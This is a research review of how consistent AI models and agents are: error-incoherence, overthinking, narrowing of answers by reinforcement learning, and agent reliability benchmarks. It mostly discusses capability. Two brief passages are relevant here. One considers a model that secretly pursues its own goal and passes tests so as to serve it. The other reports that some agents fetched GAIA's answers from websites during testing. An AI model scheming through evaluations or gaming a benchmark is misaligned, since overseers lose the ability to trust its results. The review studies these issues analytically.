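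Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors are less consistent on questions where they reason for longer. One commenter called this obvious because models write more on harder questions, but hard questions don't have to produce inconsistent errors. Suppose two models each get 70% of the same ten questions right on average, and each question has one tempting wrong answer. One model always misses the same three questions, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 30% chance of missing each question, so its error-incoherence is 0.7. Users could learn which three questions to keep away from the first model, but they couldn't predict which questions the second would miss.

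They also split the runs on each GPQA question at the median length and compared the shorter half with the longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. The same was true on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions. Question difficulty cannot explain this, because both halves are answers to the same question.

The effect of model size was less clear. The team compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on MMLU, again grouping the questions by length of reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As the models grew, the share of error from variance fell on easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. This was because bias fell at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models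 also became more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Length of reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a long, narrow valley. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million weights. Larger ones ended up closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

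Finally, the team varied the reasoning budget, a setting for how much a model should reason. Larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly *reduced* error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between runs that happened to be short and those that happened to be long.

### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In a blog post about the paper, they give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown. If this is right, they argue, researchers should worry relatively more about training AI towards badly chosen goals and less about restraining a perfect optimiser.

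RobertM thinks the experiments cannot support a conclusion like this, mainly because bias in them has little to do with goals. A small network that never reaches the bottom of the valley fails because it is a poor optimizer, not because it has a different goal. Similarly, on most of the multiple-choice questions, a model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry probably has a false belief about chemistry. This seems to be the strongest point against the paper, because a wrong goal would produce consistent errors, but so does ignorance, which is a much more common cause of wrong answers on a science test.

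He also objected to how the paper described the effect of size, because in most of the experiments larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments. He counted a clear increase in incoherence in two of three settings, the small networks and a survey he had run in 2023. In the survey, one group of people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and famous humans by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. But only eleven people did the ranking, and the survey defined coherence as how well something's behaviour fits a single set of goals, which is not what the other experiments measured. Without the survey, the evidence on size is mixed, and the revised blog post calls the relationship "inconsistent".

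Sohl-Dickstein argued that high error-incoherence would still be good news for the model with tiny errors. If such a model ever pursued a goal it had not been trained to pursue, the goal would change from one run to the next, so the bad behaviour would be less likely to build towards any one outcome. A model that secretly pursued its own goal would show bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want.

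This would be true once the model acted on its goal. During a test, though, it might answer correctly because passing served that goal, and the only errors left to measure would be unintended ones. RobertM made much the same point in an exchange with another commenter, and it is hard to see how any measurement of errors on test questions could avoid this problem.

Some of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which people usually take to mean confused thinking. One author accepted that it had caused confusion and suggested the more exact "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. Other kinds of coherence need not behave in the same way. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether models' probability judgements fit together as the rules of probability require, and found that the two most coherent models reasoned the least. But when a change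 of wording made a model reason for longer, its judgements became neither more nor less coherent.

### Long runs and longer reasoning

Runs that happened to be long were less consistent, while asking for more reasoning made most of the models slightly more consistent. These results are compatible because a long run may be a sign that the model has got into difficulty, and asking for more reasoning doesn't necessarily cause that difficulty.

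Another critic of the paper suggested instead that a short argument may make only one or two of the answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can do so for any of them. Longer runs would then scatter over more answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This explanation would fit the results equally well. Which explanation is right matters less to someone who only wants to know when to distrust a model, since a run much longer than usual is a warning sign either way.

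Models also seem to produce long reasoning for different reasons. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that more than 60% of the reasoning was redundant for every model and benchmark it examined. For DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy, which suggests that they were having difficulty. For others, including Qwen3, accuracy was about the same at any length, and the extra text mostly served no purpose. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found more repetition in longer chains of reasoning, and one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, got stuck repeating itself on the tasks it did worst on.

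To find out what longer reasoning does, rather than what it is a sign of, researchers have to make a model reason for longer. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Thinking More always Help?* Whenever a model was about to stop reasoning, they prevented it, added the word "Wait" and let it continue. They tested three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model got 82.2% right with its usual 385 or so tokens of reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens but fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

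They also measured entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers become more varied. After each "Wait", they sampled several final answers from the reasoning up to that point. On the school problems, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew to about 6,100 tokens. On harder problems, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0. If they used natural logarithms, 3.0 is the entropy of a model that picks evenly among 20 different answers.

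Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple formula. Imagine that answers lie along a line, that the model's answers form a bell curve with variance σ², and that the reward is another bell curve with variance τ², centred on the best answer. If the two centres are a distance d apart, then

average reward = exp(−d² / (2(σ² + τ²))) / √(2π(σ² + τ²))

If d is zero, more spread only lowers the reward. Otherwise, more spread raises the reward until σ² + τ² equals d², then lowers it. A darts player who always aims slightly left of the bullseye will hit it more often if her hand shakes a little, but not if it shakes a lot. Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains from extra reasoning an illusion that comes from randomness.

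This seems too strong. The formula keeps the model's aim fixed and varies only the spread, but reasoning can also improve the aim, such as when a model corrects a mistake in its arithmetic. The experiment shows that a small model becomes erratic if someone keeps forcing it to continue after it has finished. It is less clear that this applies to large models that stop on their own.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used larger models to look for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They made both kinds of comparison, asking for different amounts of reasoning and also ranking each model's five answers to the same question from shortest to longest. Accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, so they wrote tasks designed to mislead the models. One told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant facts about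 probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all questions of this kind right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% with a lot. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

On logic puzzles, accuracy fell more consistently with natural length than with requested length, a pattern similar to that for error-incoherence. In the shortest answers, the model worked through the clues in order, while in the longest it often tried every possibility and second-guessed what it had already worked out. But on the fruit questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell with both natural and requested length, so longer reasoning can itself contribute to errors.

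Some of the harm was also systematic. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Claude Opus 4 at first relied on hours of study, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predicted the grades less well. This drift was in a predictable direction, so longer reasoning probably added bias in the Hot Mess paper's sense, whether or not it also added variance. Giving the model eight or sixteen examples of students with their grades largely corrected the problem.

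### Newer evidence

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication on 2026 models, which are much stronger than Sonnet 4 or o4-mini. Newer work on related questions is mostly about accuracy.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the test that ranks five answers by length. Without distractions, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With misleading material in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks, for every model. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes it as a consistent finding that accuracy rises, peaks and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

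*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that, depending on the model, between 41% and 74% of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, and accuracy ended up 6 to 13 percentage points below the peak. Some of that drop may not be real, because the highest point of any noisy series is partly due to luck. Most of the later steps changed nothing. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes overthinking that only wastes time from overthinking that turns right answers into wrong ones.

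Larger reasoning budgets have still helped on average. *GIM* (2026) compared low and high reasoning budgets on tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. The high budget raised the scores of Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4 and other models by about as much as the gap between two leading models.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that reasoning makes runs differ. It compared how often two runs of the same task agreed with reasoning switched on and off. For Qwen3, Nemotron and Llama-3.1, they agreed in 90 to 99% of cases without reasoning and 65 to 94% with it, though for Gemini 2.5 Flash agreement rose slightly with reasoning, from 77% to 81%. These figures measure disagreement directly, so they avoid the problem with the ratio, and for most of the models they support Sutskever. However, they cover only one kind of agent task and compare some reasoning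 with none. The budget experiments suggest that when a model already reasons, a bit more reasoning makes little difference to consistency or improves it slightly.

### Averaging over many answers

The standard way to reduce variance is to run the model several times and average the answers. Averaging E independent runs divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For the model that is right 60% of the time, averaging four answers cuts the variance from 0.56 to 0.14, the error from 0.80 to 0.38, and error-incoherence from 0.70 to about 0.37. Hägele and colleagues checked this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell as predicted.

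In practice, people usually want one answer rather than an average, so they take a vote among the model's answers. Ghosal and colleagues compared voting with their method of adding "Wait" to lengthen a single chain of reasoning, using the same small model, the same school problems and a total of 16,000 tokens for each method. One very long chain made the model more erratic and lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, while a vote among many short chains made it more reliable and raised accuracy by about 10.

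*Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) reports 16 runs on each of 1,000 questions, with each run's answer counted as a vote. The vote was unanimous on 457 questions. On 201 others, the leading answer was ahead by six votes or fewer, and another 16 runs changed the winner on 33 of these. Most of the uncertainty was therefore in a fairly small group of questions, and the first 16 votes were enough to identify them.

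Voting makes a model more consistent whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among enough runs will be wrong almost every time. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect on the model itself, by narrowing the range of answers it gives. Voting is also not much use to an agent whose actions are hard to undo, because a later vote cannot reverse something one run has already done, such as sending an email to a customer.

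## How training for reasoning narrows a model's answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduces the variation in a model's answers, which voting only hides. This training rewards only right answers, but it also makes wrong answers more repetitive. A trained model may no longer find solutions that it used to find occasionally.

### Why rewarding right answers narrows them

In GRPO, a widely used version of this training, each solution gets a score that compares its reward with those of the model's other solutions to the same problem:

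score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and becomes more probable, while each wrong one scores about −0.6 and becomes less probable. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of runs, by drawing a diagram in 10% and by a clever shortcut in 1%, and gets it wrong in the other 59%. In a group of eight solutions, algebra has a 94% chance of appearing, the diagram 57% and the shortcut only 8%. A method that doesn't appear can't be rewarded, so training mostly reinforces what the model already tended to do. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this selection bias in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. They also proved that when every correct method is rewarded,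 each gains probability in proportion to what it had before. If training eliminated the wrong answers, algebra would rise from 30% to 73%, and the shortcut from 1% to 2.4%.

That proof assumes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which researchers often leave out. Without the penalty, the narrowing can go further. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, proved for a simplified case that the model ends up using a single method even if several are equally good. When one method happens to become more likely, the model uses it more often, so it earns more rewards and becomes more likely still. Training doesn't correct this, because a model that always uses algebra earns the same reward as one that varies its methods.

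However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that a model's answers should become more varied if the rewarded answers are ones it rarely gives.

### Answers and the paths to them

The entropy of a set of answers is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each answer. Five equally likely answers have an entropy of 2.32 bits. If one answer has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

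The same formula also gives the entropy of a model's reasoning paths, which can differ greatly from the entropy of its answers. A model that uses five methods equally often and always arrives at 42 has a path entropy of 2.32 bits and an answer entropy of zero. This model is completely repeatable for a user who wants only the answer, but not for someone who has to check its reasoning.

Dang and colleagues measured both kinds of variety in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, using 100 solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems. They counted the different answers and the different sequences of arithmetic operations, and compared the wording. Variety fell on all three measures during training, until the model assigned most of its probability to a single line of reasoning for each problem. The model was fine-tuned on worked solutions, so reinforcement learning is not the only kind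 of training that narrows a model.

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) collected 256 responses to each question from two small Qwen models, before and after reinforcement learning. They grouped the responses by final answer, whether or not it was right. After training, the entropy of the final answers was lower at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original models almost never got right.

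After training, the smaller model's accuracy on 500 test questions rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, and the share of questions on which its most common answer was right rose from 72.0% to 80.8%. But on the hardest questions its answers became less varied, and most were wrong. Someone who asks such a question twice is now more likely to get the same wrong answer both times, and may take the agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

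This is a little surprising. Gai and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong answers will become more varied, because training penalizes the most common mistakes the most. The likely explanation is that every attempt at the hardest problems fails, so training penalizes none of them. The model's behaviour on these problems then changes only as a side effect of what it learns from easier ones.

### Solving a problem at least once

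Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, to find out whether a model can solve a problem at all. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a question in 2% of runs has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 runs. If training removes the path that led to the solution, the chance is zero however many runs there are.

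Average accuracy can rise while this happens. Kim and colleagues give the example of two models answering three questions. The first solves two of them 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, while the second solves each question half the time. The first model's average accuracy is 60%, against 50% for the second. But given 256 runs per question, the first solves only about 85% of the questions at least once, on average, while the second is practically certain to solve all three.

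In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a separate experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

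Yue and colleagues checked whether the original models were just guessing, since a lucky guess counts as a success. They read the reasoning on the hardest school problems the original model had solved, and for 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was properly reasoned. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the original's, but this recovered only part of the loss.

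### Whether training adds abilities

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training only sharpens abilities the original model already has. The largest recent study supporting this view, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), compared 14 open models with their original versions on tasks for AI agents. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, when it tried each task 128 times.

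| Outcome over 128 runs | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The original model needed only about three attempts per task to overtake the trained one. The developers had not fully disclosed how they trained these models, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole result. The original models also had a special prompt and more forgiving software for reading their commands. The trained models mostly did worse with this help, so they were tested without it.

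Two smaller studies from November 2026 also support sharpening, though neither is strong evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained one solved 19. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but a difference of one problem could easily be chance. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a model with a billion weights during training. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening because the original model could already solve nearly all the problems, but the rise in that share differs from the loss that Yue and colleagues found.

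However, Cai, Fang and colleagues (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026) raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while standard training lowered it by 0.5. They first identified the problems each model could barely solve or not solve at all, then showed it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The gain may therefore come as much from those solutions as from the rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, notes that a much longer training recipe, ProRL, expanded what models could solve on some difficult tasks but levelled off on others.

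Kim and colleagues found some evidence against pure sharpening. Fine-tuning the original model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy by less than one percentage point, while fine-tuning it on the trained model's solutions raised it by 11.6 points, to about the trained model's level. The trained model was evidently writing better solutions, not just producing some of the original model's solutions more often.

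Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so a solution described as "absent" from the original model is just too rare to appear in a few hundred attempts. If training raised its probability from one in a million to one in two, this would technically be sharpening, but anyone using the model would call it a new ability. The evidence favours sharpening for standard training of open models with up to about 35 billion weights. There is much less evidence about longer training or the largest models.

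### The price in entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models and found that their performance rose as their entropy fell. This was the entropy of the next word, not of the final answer. A simple formula fitted the results well:

R = −a·eᴴ + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training. When entropy reaches zero, R equals b − a and the formula allows no further improvement. The models approached this limit quickly. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, they lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their total gain in performance.

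*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models only for low entropy, without checking whether their answers were right, and the models still got better at reasoning. This fits the sharpening view, since the training could only make outputs that were already likely even more likely.

However, the formula seems to hold only when nobody intervenes. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added a bonus for variety whenever a model's entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose higher than without the bonus.

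### More repeatable, but harder to check

These results count against the premise that reasoning makes AI less predictable, if "less predictable" means that repeated runs differ more. The share of WebShop tasks with the same outcome in all 128 runs rose from 12% to 70%. There is also little sign that the trained models reasoned in ways a person would find strange, though the evidence is very limited. Yue and colleagues examined solutions to two competition problems and found that the trained model wrote ones the original model would have been quite likely to write, and the original had learned mostly from human text.

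These experiments mostly measure the effect of training, not of longer reasoning. Oh and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in their main comparisons, and the models Kim and colleagues studied wrote no more after training than before. Each step can become more predictable while the number of steps grows, so the findings are compatible with the earlier evidence that switching reasoning on makes runs differ more.

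As a model's answers become more repeatable, its confidence also becomes a weaker sign that they are right. Jin and colleagues found that before training, a model gave clearly higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. After training, it gave higher probabilities to both, and the gap between them shrank. This overconfidence grew when the researchers lowered entropy further and shrank when they raised it. Low confidence can warn users that an answer may be wrong, and collapsing entropy removes some of that warning.

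### Keeping some variety

Some of the narrowing comes from technical details of the training. GRPO limits how much one update can change a word's probability, usually to about 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% in one update, so rare words take a long time to become common. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the limit on increases reduces entropy even if the rewards are random. When Jin and colleagues raised this limit to 28%, entropy stopped collapsing and rose.

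Other methods change the rewards or the sampling. Gai and colleagues gave rare correct solutions a larger reward than common ones, which improved accuracy and pass@k. They also found that a general bonus for variety helps on puzzles with many solutions but hurts on problems with few, because it also encourages varied mistakes. Oh and colleagues raised the sampling temperature during training on tasks a model kept failing and lowered it on tasks it had mastered. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, ordinary training raised accuracy from 20.7% to 46.5% but cut pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. With their method, accuracy reached 61.1% and pass@128 fell only to 69.7%.

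Dang and colleagues used a simpler remedy, averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the same model. The averaged model kept most of the early version's variety and was at least as accurate as the late one.

### Similar answers from different models

Different models often give similar answers too, so using several of them doesn't easily restore variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

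Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Pairs of responses that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 in 20 to 32% of cases. The original responses scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. But nobody has asked people to do the same task under the same conditions, and many might choose a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied.

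Different models make similar mistakes, which matters more than their use of similar metaphors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This makes it easier to predict one model's errors from another's, but it makes a second model less useful for checking the first.

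## How consistent AI agents are when a task is repeated

Pass@k measures whether a model can solve a problem at least once in k attempts, but people who give a job to an AI agent usually care more about whether it will succeed every time.

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly. The first always solves the same eight and fails the other two. The second has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both succeed 80% of the time on average.

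| | Always solves the same 8 of 10 | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. If p is an agent's chance of success on a task, pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all the tasks. The last row uses

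outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

which is 1 if every task always has the same outcome and 0 if every task is a coin toss. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the number means little without the success rate beside it.

In practice, researchers have to estimate p from a few runs, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, for example, the second agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because on a third of the tasks it would succeed in all five runs by luck.

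### Fifteen models, five runs each

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a team at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team used two benchmarks and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks in which the agent has to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and helps simulated customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

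The team took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same. Robustness is whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data arrives in a different format or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability here means only whether the agent's confidence matches its results. Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does. Overall reliability is the average of the first three. The team left safety out because averaging would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but does something disastrous the other 1%.

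Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but not in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs can vary more.

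The comparison of reasoning models with other models bears most directly on Sutskever's claim. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, although they were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. They did no worse despite a slight disadvantage. The team set the other models' temperature to zero to remove random word choice, but the reasoning models didn't offer that setting and ran on their defaults, which added a source of variation. However, the team compared different models rather than the same models with and without reasoning, so some other difference may explain the result.

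After each task, the team also asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA their ratings were no better than older models' at separating successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check.

In the robustness tests, most agents still performed well when the team made tool calls fail at random. Oddly, performance fell more, particularly on GAIA, when the team reworded the instructions as a hurried person might type them, with typos and abbreviations. An agent could therefore fail at a task for one customer just after completing it for another who phrased the request differently.

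### Is reliability really standing still?

The scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, are somewhat more encouraging. The four most accurate agents, which succeeded 75 to 80% of the time, also had the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. The lowest score, 0.55, went to an agent that succeeded half the time. The least accurate agent, at 17%, came fifth with 0.80, presumably because failing a task every time also counts as consistent.

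This pattern is partly arithmetic, since an agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails has little room to vary. The team accepts that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but replies that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in consistency, like the two in the table. This is right, but consistency should still improve on any fixed set of tasks as models master it. Overall reliability also had limited room to rise because twelve of the fifteen agents already scored above 0.9 for robustness.

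The scores are easier to interpret as the share of tasks with mixed results. With five runs per task, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An outcome consistency of 0.87 therefore means that between about 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed results. For the agent that scored 0.55, the share is between 47% and 70%.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. (A scaffold, or harness, is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step.) The study set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be on settings chosen for accuracy. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, and the final version corrects it. Some agents went straight to websites that host GAIA's answers, so the team blocked those sites. In late November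 2026 the dashboard still showed only the original 15 agents, which did not include GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.

### Newer agents

Some newer agents look much more consistent. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, in which an agent operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. On its low reasoning setting, Astra averaged 90.8%, give or take 1.8 percentage points from one repeat to the next. If it had an independent 90.8% chance of solving each task, its average should have varied by about 4 points. So Astra seems closer to an agent that solves the same tasks every time. This is only a rough inference, because five repeats are too few to measure the spread precisely and OSWorld gives partial credit, which reduces the variation in scores.

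Other studies from the same autumn found much more variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks five times with each of five models. The tasks came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs, and each result was graded as pass, partial or fail. The share of tasks that did not get the same grade all five times ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

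On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. A leaderboard based on one run would report a success rate of about 19%, which is accurate as an average but doesn't show that Sonnet passed half of those 24 tasks only some of the time.

Sonnet's results changed category between runs on 25% of the 87 tasks. Sediqin and colleagues also ran a separate campaign, with the same set-up, on 50 tasks drawn at random from those 87. At the 25% rate, about 13 of the 50 would have been unstable, but 23 (46%) were. Five runs per task are evidently too few to rank models by consistency unless the differences are large.

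The Terminal-Bench analysis used public results from newer models on 66 tasks that involve working in a computer's command line. Between 27% and 42% of tasks switched between pass and fail over five runs. Of the models' 180 first-run passes, 68 were followed by at least one failure in the four repeats, including 21 of the 43 by Claude Fable 5.1. First-run passes also tended to be better than the repeats, as luck would produce, because some were good runs on tasks the model often fails. First-run failures tended to be worse than the repeats, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average score on Agents' Last Exam.

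In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on open Qwen3.5 models four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA folds. In each task, the agent had to find a published specialist program and work out how to run it. The researchers varied five things a user can set: how much the agent knew at the start, whether it reasoned, how firmly the prompt told it to check its work, how long it had and how large the model was. They ran all 432 resulting configurations five times on each task.

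In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished in some runs and ran out of time in others. This happened in 18% of configurations for a set of astronomy questions and 72% for RNA folding. The agents had only 5 to 20 minutes, so part of the variation probably comes from runs that were close to the deadline. With an hour, the results might vary less.

### Why the results differ so much

The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ in how close they are to the limit of what each agent can do. An agent can only give mixed results on tasks where its chance of success is well away from both 0 and 100%. GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered the OSWorld tasks, while Sonnet passed fewer than one in five of its runs on Agents' Last Exam and had only half mastered many of the other tasks. Sonnet's scores also hardly varied on most tasks but varied a lot on a minority. On a scale from 0 to 1, its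 scores had a standard deviation of 0.007 for the median task and 0.35 for the tasks that changed category.

Consistency also depends on the kind of task. Agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench than on GAIA, where they can search the open web in many ways. An airline agent in τ-bench has a short list of possible actions, so two runs that begin differently may still end with the same refund.

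In the scientific tasks, what Wiedmann and colleagues told the agent at the start affected its results more than the size of the model or the time limit did. Extra time helped mainly when the agent knew enough, or was capable enough, to use it. The scaffold can also change results by a lot. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on OSWorld through two scaffolds. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 61.8% with one and 75.6% with the other, but at high effort it scored slightly higher with the first.

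Finally, the studies measure different things. Agents' Last Exam includes a "partial" category, so a result can change without switching between success and failure, while the 42% in the scientific tasks refers to whether agents finished at all. Nobody has run the same agents on all these benchmarks with the same scaffold and scoring, so how much each factor contributes is unknown. Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam, which suggests that consistency depends on both the model and the type of task.

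### What happens during long tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. The simplest assumption is that it has the same chance of failing in every minute of work. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found that this assumption fitted early data fairly well, but later analyses found that success rates fell more slowly than it predicts as tasks got longer. Ord concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

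*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one, and half of all tasks are easy. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks. It completes 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, which is far above the 25% expected if every task had a 50% chance each hour. The risk appears to drop after the first hour, even though it never changes within any task, because the runs still going after an hour are mostly on easy tasks.

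Repeating a task can help tell these explanations apart. In the same example, the chance of completing a one-hour task twice in a row is also 41%, because two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the risk grew during a task, two one-hour runs would be more likely to both succeed than one two-hour run would be to succeed.

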